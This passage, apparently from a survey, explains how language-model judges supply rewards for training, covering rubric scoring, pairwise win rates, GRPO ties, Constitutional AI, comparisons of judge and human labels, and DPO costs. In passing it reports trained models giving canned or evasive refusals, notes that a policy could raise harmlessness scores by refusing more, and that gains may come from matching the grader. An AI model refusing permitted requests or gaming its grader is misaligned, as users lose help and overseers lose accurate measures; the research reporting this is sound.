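where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that this summary is better. The loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.575, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.30 between the two rewards. A plain win would push the gap as wide as training allowed. The soft label therefore tells the reward model that the summaries are close.

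Averaging the two orders before picking a winner is important because even a judge that contradicts itself is often more confident in one order than in the other. In the example, the summary wins in one order and loses in the other, so counting wins would give a tie, while averaging gives the summary a narrow win. When Wang and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B choose either response or a tie, averaging first raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

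Averaging the scores from both orders doubles the number of calls, and it can't recover a preference that the judge's scores don't contain. If a judge gives a summary 0.99 when it appears first and 0.02 when it appears second, we learn almost nothing about the summary from the average of 0.505.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

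$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge's verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the denominator leaves them out so that a perfect response scores 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies the paper's rubric to two invented responses. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full dose. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

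| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the safer dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 2 | No | No |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |
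| Reward | | 7/22 = 0.32 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The safe answer scores higher than the dangerous one, but not by much. Under Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum can't enforce that rule, so the dangerous answer still gets partial credit for its arithmetic.

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used simpler weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which left the judge to weigh the criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 medical or 20,000 science questions, with 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

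The single mark did best overall. Compared with asking for a mark without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence of real improvement because each question has a fixed right answer. HealthBench scores also come from a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading both there and during training, so some of that gain may come from matching the grader.

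Much of the benefit depends on who or what writes the rubric. In most of the experiments, a strong language model wrote one for each question after seeing a reference answer. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions, the final scores were:

| Judge's guidance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
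| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer provided about two-thirds of the gain, so breaking the grading into separate criteria helps by itself. But a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

The exact weights seem to matter less. In one test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that many rubric items are redundant. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points when a few items were randomly deleted from a judge's training data and the judge was retrained.

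Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short rubrics based on what distinguishes a good response from a bad one. With those rubrics, a frozen 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three tests of agreement with preference labels, slightly above the best fine-tuned alternative they listed (85.2%). Fine-tuning the judge as well raised the average to 87.0%. Even with a frozen judge, the system needed preference labels, because the rubric writer was trained on 3,000 labeled pairs.

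### Win rates in a response group

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, while a comparison gives a number for each pair. The usual solution is to compare every response in the group with every other and use its win rate as the reward:

$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{\text{number of responses that } i \text{ beats}}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the size of the group. If a summary of the beach post beats two of the three others in its group, its reward is 0.67.

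Comparing every pair of $N$ responses takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, so a group of four needs 6, a group of eight needs 28 and a group of sixteen needs 120. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the number. Judging each pair in both orders doubles it again, whereas scoring responses individually takes only $N$ calls. *ArenaRL* (2026) therefore treats full comparison as impractical for large groups during training and uses it mainly to check methods that need fewer calls.

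One cheaper method is a knockout tournament. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, shuffled eight responses into four pairs, gave each winner a point and sent it on to the next round. That takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. Repeating the tournament with new pairings makes an unlucky early draw matter less. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research answers, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. After one pass through the training data, the results were:

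| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| Every pair | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

Comparisons clearly beat separate marks at this point, but they took much longer to run. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, because the results come from single training runs and there is no obvious reason why a fourth tournament should lower the score by six points. After a second pass, four tournaments scored 55.0 and three scored 47.8, while the best method with separate marks had caught up with full comparison, at 50.7 against 50.6. The training judge also graded the final answers, which may favour every method.

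Similar rewards work for images. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) compares each image with the others in its group and ranks it by the results. It shows the judge each pair in both orders because every judge tested favoured the image shown first. According to an automatic image scorer, the trained model's win rate over the original model was 10.2 percentage points higher than with a reward based on ratings.

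A win rate measures a response's quality only relative to the others in its group. The best of eight terrible responses gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones, and without ties the group's average is always 0.5. Yang and colleagues therefore couldn't use the training reward to tell whether the policy was improving, and had to test the policy separately.

### Why ties matter

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method that trains on response groups, turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's average $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

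$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. When every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the computation used to produce the responses and verdicts is wasted.

Partial ties also hide information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gives the example of a group in which six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal responses form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The advantages are about 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the 0.6 and −2.56 for the 0. The policy learns a lot about what to avoid but can't learn which of the six good responses is best.

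Breaking ties doesn't always help, though. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 can produce advantages as large as a group with rewards of 0 and 1. The policy then trains on the 0.01 difference even if it is only noise in the judge's answer.

### Testing the choices in training

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested three of these choices by changing one at a time. It trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The training questions came from Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science datasets, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, and each policy wrote eight responses per question. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on held-out questions from both datasets, on HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions.

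In the standard setup, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. The table shows the published scores, averaged over both policies and both judges, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Setup | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.5 | 29.5 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 34.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 48.7 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
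| Verdict, then critique | 20.9 | 30.2 | 48.1 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Verdict only | 20.5 | 29.7 | 47.0 | 42.6 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one call | 20.2 | 28.8 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 33.9 |

The differences are small, and many individual ones are within the variation between repeated runs. The patterns across runs are more informative.

Ratings beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, winning seven of eight with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. A plausible reason for the difference is that a weak judge can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7, so the extra detail in its ratings is partly noise. Ratings also reduced ties with every combination of policy, judge and subject.

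Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best score in 12 of 16 cases. It mainly helped the weaker judge, raising its average from 34.1 to 35.9. The stronger judge's average barely changed. A model writes from left to right, so a critique can only influence a verdict that comes after it. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critiques lead it to wrong verdicts.

That doesn't explain why asking for a critique after the verdict should do better than asking for none, since the verdict comes first in both cases. Yet with Qwen3-1.7B and the stronger judge on medical questions, the tie rate was 36.2% with a later critique and 69.4% without one. The difference may come from the prompts' wording or from how the training runs diverged.

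Judging all criteria together takes far fewer calls. The medical questions have 7.5 criteria on average, so a group of eight responses needs about 60 calls when each criterion is judged separately, but only eight when they are judged together. Judging them together lowered scores in most comparisons. It also made the weaker judge more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. With Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, its tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

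Even so, the policy's score in that case fell only from 51.6 to 49.4 on RaR-Science and from 55.8 to 54.7 on ResearchQA. When the stronger judge gave no critique on medical questions, 38.8% of groups had identical rewards, and the final scores were no worse than in the standard setup. Ties waste compute, but a policy can apparently learn nearly as much from the remaining groups.

The experiments with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were less conclusive. Ratings did better on three of four tests. Putting the verdict before the critique also did better on three, but it lowered the RaR-Medicine score from 53.3 to 49.8. Judging the criteria together did better on two tests and worse on the other two.

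A judge's scores can also improve responses without training. In a separate test, the researchers had a policy write several responses and kept the one a judge rated highest. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points with four responses and 17.2 points with forty.

### More accurate judgements, worse policies

The study's main finding is that more accurate judgements did not always lead to better policies. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Switching to ratings made the stronger judge less accurate in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings made the weaker judge more accurate in three of four combinations, but the policies trained with it did worse in five of eight comparisons.

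A judge that makes more errors can do less harm to training, because the advantages depend on how rewards compare within a group. Suppose a judge wrongly credits all eight responses in a group with citing evidence. Its eight errors raise every reward by the same amount and leave the advantages unchanged. Another judge might make only one error, but if that error moves the worst response to the top, training reinforces that response.

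The evidence is narrower than the headline finding. The researchers scored true-or-false verdicts against a majority vote, but gave ratings partial credit for being close to the stronger models' average, so the two accuracy figures don't measure quite the same thing. In the other two experiments, the more accurate methods mostly trained better policies too. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight cases and usually the best policies, while judging criteria together generally lowered accuracy and produced worse policies.

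Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal with reward models. One that matched human preferences 74.2% of the time trained a better summarizer than one that matched them 77.9% of the time. They concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result. This costs much more than checking verdicts against a fixed set of answers, so developers usually start with the fixed set.

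## Training on the judge's verdicts, directly or through a reward model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a chat assistant to handle harmful requests without human labels of which responses were harmful. A judge produced those labels, guided by 16 written principles that they called a constitution. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

### Constitutional AI

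Training had two stages and used the judge only in the second. The first stage began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not careful. For example, it would recommend an app to someone who asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked it to criticize that answer under a randomly drawn principle, and then had it write a new one. They repeated this to get four rewrites per prompt, then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites along with ordinary helpful answers.

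In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and the judge chose between them by answering a multiple-choice question based on one of the principles. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judge was a pretrained language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, so it counts as frozen. Its probabilities for the two options became a soft label.

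| Ingredient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | People |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 182,831 | The judge |
| Harmful prompts for the first stage | 42,496 | People |
| Further harmful prompts | 140,335 | A language model |
| Principles | 16 | The researchers |

A single reward model learned from both sets of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then went ahead as it would with human labels.

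The principles put the judge's standard in a form that people could read, whereas nobody can read through tens of thousands of human labels and say what standard they contain. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout. In the first stage, adding principles made the rewrites more varied but no more harmless, as scored by a reward model trained on human labels.

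Principles are also easy to change. With too much training, the policy responded harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or reassured them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

Training on the judge's probabilities (soft labels) worked much better than training on plain wins and losses. When the researchers had the judge reason first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. For this version they used the helpful model as the judge because it reasoned better. That model had been trained on human labels for helpfulness but not for harm.

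Crowdworkers made about 18,000 comparisons between the trained models. They found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained with the judge was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the other model often gave canned refusals.

That is weak evidence that the judge's labels were better than people's. The human labels for harm came from a period when the instructions probably led workers to favour evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The human-labeled model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge probably lowered its score. That model also skipped the stage of imitating rewritten answers.

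### The first direct comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues had people and the judge, PaLM 2 Large, label the same pairs of responses for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. The much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small served as both reward model and policy. Evaluators then ranked responses to about 2,000 prompts, with three people rating each set. On the harmlessness task, where many responses were equally safe, they instead marked each response as harmless or harmful.

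| Human evaluation | Judge labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% | |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

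The small differences on the first two tasks are not statistically significant. In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred the judge-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Much of the gain in summaries came from length. Summaries from both trained policies averaged about 162 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. The adjusted figures estimate how often each policy would win if its summaries were the same length as the starting model's.

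The judge's labels did significantly better than human labels only on harmlessness. The evaluators didn't rate how useful those replies were, so a policy could have raised its score by refusing more often. The human labels may also have been poor, which would make outperforming them a modest achievement. A reward model trained on them matched held-out human labels 72.1% of the time for harm, compared with 79.3% for summaries. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

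Larger judges agreed with people more often and were less likely to pick the same position after the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

When the largest judge stuck to a position, it was nearly always the first. The two smaller judges nearly always stuck to the second.

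Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78.0% agreement with human labelers to the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues estimated between people. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it should, because Lee's team tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident.

The prompt made a smaller difference, and more elaborate methods sometimes lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples reduced agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, though adding two raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement on summaries in every setting, to as low as 72.8%. The researchers used human labels to pick the best prompt for each task, so the judge still relied on some human feedback.

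It is less clear how much a judge's agreement with people affects the finished policy. When the Extra-Small model did the labeling, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the Large model did it. After adjusting for length, both figures are 59%. These two judges differ by about fifteen points in their agreement with people, yet a two-point difference appeared to matter more in another experiment. There, a better prompt raised the Large judge's agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those from the weaker prompt's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Noise may explain part of this, since the recipe that won 71% of comparisons with the starting model in the main evaluation won 67% in this one.

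Combining the two kinds of label didn't help either. With a reward model trained on both, the summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

With equal numbers of labels, the judge's labels worked about as well as people's on two tasks, at less than a tenth of the estimated cost. That estimate uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. The evidence comes from one company, which used a 2023 model family and tested only short outputs, with summaries limited to 128 tokens. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers adjusted for length.

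### Spending the same money on each

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labeled and synthetic data at equal cost, because developers usually have a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of labels. They estimated that a human-labeled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human-labeled examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations.

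They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this leaves a loss that needs only the policy and the starting model $\rho$:

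$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO is a third way to use a judge's labels. As with distilled feedback, the judge finishes labeling before training starts, but the policy learns directly from the labeled pairs.

Banerjee and colleagues compared synthetic and human data for training three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and pairs of responses, and a frozen Qwen-3-32B picked the better response by a majority of 32 votes, with the order of the responses randomized. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and more data after that helped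 little or made results worse.

Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness only when the researchers spent $13,000 on it, and then for only two of the three models. It never did so on summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 72% of the time after synthetic training and 59% after human-labeled training. Mixing the two sources at $13,000 gave between 52% and 56%. Lee and colleagues also gained nothing from combining them.

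Training with a small amount of human data could make the model worse. Before any training, Qwen-2.5-7B beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After $300 worth of human data, that fell to 20%, and it took about $7,800 worth to get back to 41%.

These results compare whole datasets, so they are weaker evidence about the labels alone. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then trained on the comparisons. The human-labeled summaries date from 2020, and a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, so some of the synthetic data's advantage probably came from better text to imitate. The price of the human data is an estimate from another project. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the results. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with each of two researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

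A judge's labels can also train both a reward model and a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge rates responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the ratings determine which response in a pair is preferred. With one method of choosing pairs, the reward model gained 0.224 on a standard test, from a base of 0.290. A policy trained on the same data with DPO gained only 0.023 on average across four tests, from a base of 0.506. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a large gain in a reward model evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain in a policy.

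A cheap labeler can be fine-tuned instead of frozen. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) fine-tunes a weak model on some human labels and uses it to label the remaining data. Policies trained this way sometimes matched or beat those trained on human labels alone.

### Scoring without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tested direct feedback, with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained on distilled feedback from the same judge. When evaluators compared the two policies' summaries, they preferred those from direct feedback 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpfulness, they preferred the replies from direct feedback to the starting model's 66% of the time, even though the judge was an exact copy of the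 starting model.

The researchers suggest that direct feedback worked better because it avoids both the errors a reward model makes in imitating the judge and the staleness of a fixed reward model. The first explanation looks doubtful, because there is no sign that imitation reduced accuracy. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched people's choices 66.4% of the time, while the judge itself matched them 62.7% of the time, though on a different set of pairs.

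Position bias may be a more important difference between the two methods. For distilled feedback, the small judge chose between two summaries, and more than half the time it picked the same position regardless of which summary was there. For direct feedback, it scored one summary at a time, so this bias could not arise.

A later study supports this explanation. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked ten judges both to score responses and to choose between them, on the same three kinds of task. The scores agreed with human labels more often than the choices did in all 28 possible comparisons.

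| Judge | Summaries: scores / choices | Helpfulness: scores / choices | Harmlessness: scores / choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3% / 65.7% | 72.1% / 66.4% | 61.9% / 61.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 71.2% | 73.9% / 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |

The test somewhat disadvantaged choices. He and colleagues measured accuracy in each order and averaged the two figures, so a judge that changed its answer when the order was swapped got one right and one wrong. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before picking a winner, as Lee and colleagues did, would probably have gotten some of those pairs right.

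He and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of feedback. Their own method has the policy write several responses to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each, and trains the policy to imitate its own responses, giving the better ones more weight. The weight for a response with advantage $A$ is

$$w = e^{A/(\alpha+\beta)} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

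where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities that the starting and current policies give to the response. The second factor reduces the weight of responses that the policy has become much more likely to write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how far the policy can move from the starting model and from its latest version. If they add up to 1, a response one standard deviation above average gets about seven times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below, before the second factor.

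| Training method | Judge's feedback | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fresh responses | Choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | Scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| He and colleagues' method | Scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

The figures are win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. PPO is the traditional reinforcement learning algorithm for human feedback, and RLOO is a simpler one that compares several responses to the same prompt. With the same kind of feedback, win rates on summaries ranged from 66% to 98%, so the training algorithm mattered more than whether the feedback was scores or choices. The 98% calls for some caution because those summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with about 160 for RLOO and 207 for DPO, and because He and colleagues reported each method's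 best checkpoint.

Direct scoring without a rubric or reference answer did worse on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites their work and describes such scores as a poor reward. One plausible reason for the difference is that a judge can check a summary against the post in its prompt but must check a medical answer against its own knowledge.

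One argument for keeping the reward model is that a prompted judge may not distinguish between similar attempts. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a reward that combines a plan's chance of working with a score for the quality of its reasoning. If a judge gives every plan in a response group the same quality score, the reward ranks the plans only by their chance of working. The paper's reward model was trained on good reasoning alongside deliberately damaged versions for the same problem, so that it would learn to tell similar attempts apart. The ranking result follows from the algebra, but it counts against a prompted judge only if the judge's scores are almost constant, which depends on the judge, the prompt and how the developer reads the score.

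### What developers disclose

Companies report using judges alongside other rewards. Alibaba, for example, used a mix of rules, a judge and a reward model for Qwen3. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many systems that use AI feedback still keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

The more recent *Thomson* report describes how Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, improved Qwen3.5-397B, a model with publicly available weights, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The developers used other publicly available models as judges and trained their own model to follow custom constitutions. The final model outperformed those judges on the developers' benchmarks, and the developers suggest that it could replace the judges in future versions. They estimate that computing for the final training run cost under $450,000. Total development cost about $40 million, including payments to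 experts and staff.

Constitutions can still be used to change a model's values, as in Anthropic's work. Thomson's largest model scored 97.3 on a test of political neutrality, up from 51.5 for the original Qwen model, but its score on a safety robustness test fell from 66.7 to 60.3. The developers also changed the training data and much else, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the judges.

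Publicly available models also make it easier to keep a judge frozen, which is partly why Banerjee and colleagues chose them.

### How closely this follows human feedback

Distilled feedback is the same procedure that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, with a different labeler. Liu, Shi and Sun write it as a single substitution, in which the probability that a person prefers one response gives way to the probability that a judge does:

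$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Lambert notes that developers give a judge much the same instructions they would give human labelers. One widely used prompt includes instructions to be objective and to ignore the order and length of the responses.

But the two probabilities mean different things. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a response, the 60% measures how much people disagree, while a judge's 60% describes one model's uncertainty about its next word. A judge may still give one response 99% when people are evenly divided.

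This matters because the Bradley–Terry model turns a probability $p$ into a gap between two rewards:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward model must score the two responses 4.6 apart to match a 99% label, but only 0.41 apart to match a 60% label. Bai and colleagues limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which cut the largest gap the labels could require by more than 90%. Christiano and colleagues had a similar safeguard, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption allowed for occasional mistakes, whereas the limit on probabilities corrected a judge that was overconfident on nearly every pair. Bai and colleagues also drew principles at random, which gave the labels some of the variety that comes from having many labelers.

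Christiano's method also kept sending new clips to people as the policy changed, while Lee and colleagues' judge labeled a fixed set of pairs once, before training. A judge can instead label new responses throughout training, as one did in He and colleagues' experiments.

Direct feedback is closer to a person scoring an agent live. The trainer or judge scores what the policy has just done, and the policy learns from that score immediately. COACH is the closest match, since it puts the trainer's signal straight into the policy update. TAMER instead fits a model of the trainer's signals and acts on its predictions, so it already had something like a reward model. The choice between direct and distilled feedback therefore predates language-model judges.

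A human trainer's standard can depend on the learner's past behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people who had watched a virtual dog behave badly praised the same step that others punished. A frozen judge that scores one response at a time doesn't see the policy's earlier work, so its standard doesn't rise as the policy improves. The training algorithm makes that adjustment instead. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the judge's score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get the advantage. For example, a summary that gets 7.1 out of 10 has a score of about 0.36 after rescaling. If the network predicts 0.20, the advantage is 0.16 and training makes the summary more likely. Later, when the policy is better and the network predicts 0.50, the same summary has an advantage of −0.14 and training makes it less likely.

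*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also leaves this subtraction to the algorithm, which compares each rubric score with the average for its response group. It trains the model that writes the rubrics as well, so the scoring standard can change during training.

People were more consistent when comparing responses, whereas the model judges in He and colleagues' study were more accurate when scoring them. But Yang and colleagues got better early results by having a judge compare responses in tournaments, so it is still unclear which method works better in training.

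Win rates within a response group resemble COACH's feedback more than single scores do, because they depend on the policy's current behaviour. As the policy improves, a response of the same quality wins less often. But a win rate ignores how much better one response is than another. Suppose three responses have true values of 1, 2 and 9. Their average is 4, so their advantages are −3, −2 and +5. Their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes the middle response look average when it is well below average. A win rate also depends on luck, since the same response may be compared with strong responses in one group and weak ones in another.

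Human trainers can also object when an agent stops improving, as they did when the dog kept repeating its roundabout route. If summaries are scored by their win rates against each other, eight copies of the same mediocre summary tie, and the scores don't reflect the lack of improvement.

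## Frozen judges for agents in games and simulated robots

A judge can read a summary exactly as the policy wrote it, but an agent in a game or a robot simulator produces key presses, joint angles and screens of pixels, which a developer must first turn into words or images that the judge can read. The judge can't reward anything this conversion leaves out. If the description covers only whether a robot crossed the room, one that dragged its hind legs gets the same score as one that walked.

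These agents also act far more often than a language model finishes a summary. A game-playing agent may train for a billion steps, and calling a large model at every step would cost too much. Most design choices in this area address one of these two problems.

### A yes-or-no reward from a prompt

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, had GPT-3 judge how episodes of simple games turned out. Their prompt has four parts:

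1. A description of the task.
2. The user's objective, given as a few examples or a short description.
3. The outcome of the episode, which a program converts into text.
4. A question asking whether that outcome meets the objective.

A second short program, the parser, then turns a "yes" into a reward of 1 and a "no" into 0. The researchers had to write both programs by hand for each task.

The first task was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The agent played the second role on behalf of users with different ideas of fairness. For example, one user would reject any share below 30%, and another any share below 60%. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional supervised model on the same examples that the judge saw in its prompt.

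With ten labeled examples, the judge and the supervised model did about equally well. With only one example, the supervised model got worse, while the judge, which also received a short explanation of the label, stayed accurate. Removing the explanation lowered the judge's labeling accuracy by an average of 31.67 percentage points and the trained agent's accuracy by 28.8 points. Much of the judge's accuracy therefore depended on the explanation, which the supervised model never received because it couldn't read text. These results are good evidence that a user can tell a judge what they want in a sentence or two, but much weaker evidence that a judge learns more than a supervised model from the same data.

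In the second task, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples. They described two-player games with four possible outcomes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and asked which outcomes met a well-known standard, such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff. The baseline was the same prompt without the standard. Shuffling the payoffs between outcomes made GPT-3 less accurate for most standards, and the researchers suspect that its training data included these games with their usual payoffs.

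In the third task, an agent named Alice negotiated with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. The user specified a negotiating style, such as stubborn or competitive, by giving three example negotiations, each with a verdict and an explanation. The supervised model needed hundreds more examples to match the judge's accuracy.

| Task | Labels: judge / baseline | Trained agent: judge / baseline | Agent trained on the true reward |
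|---|---|---|---|
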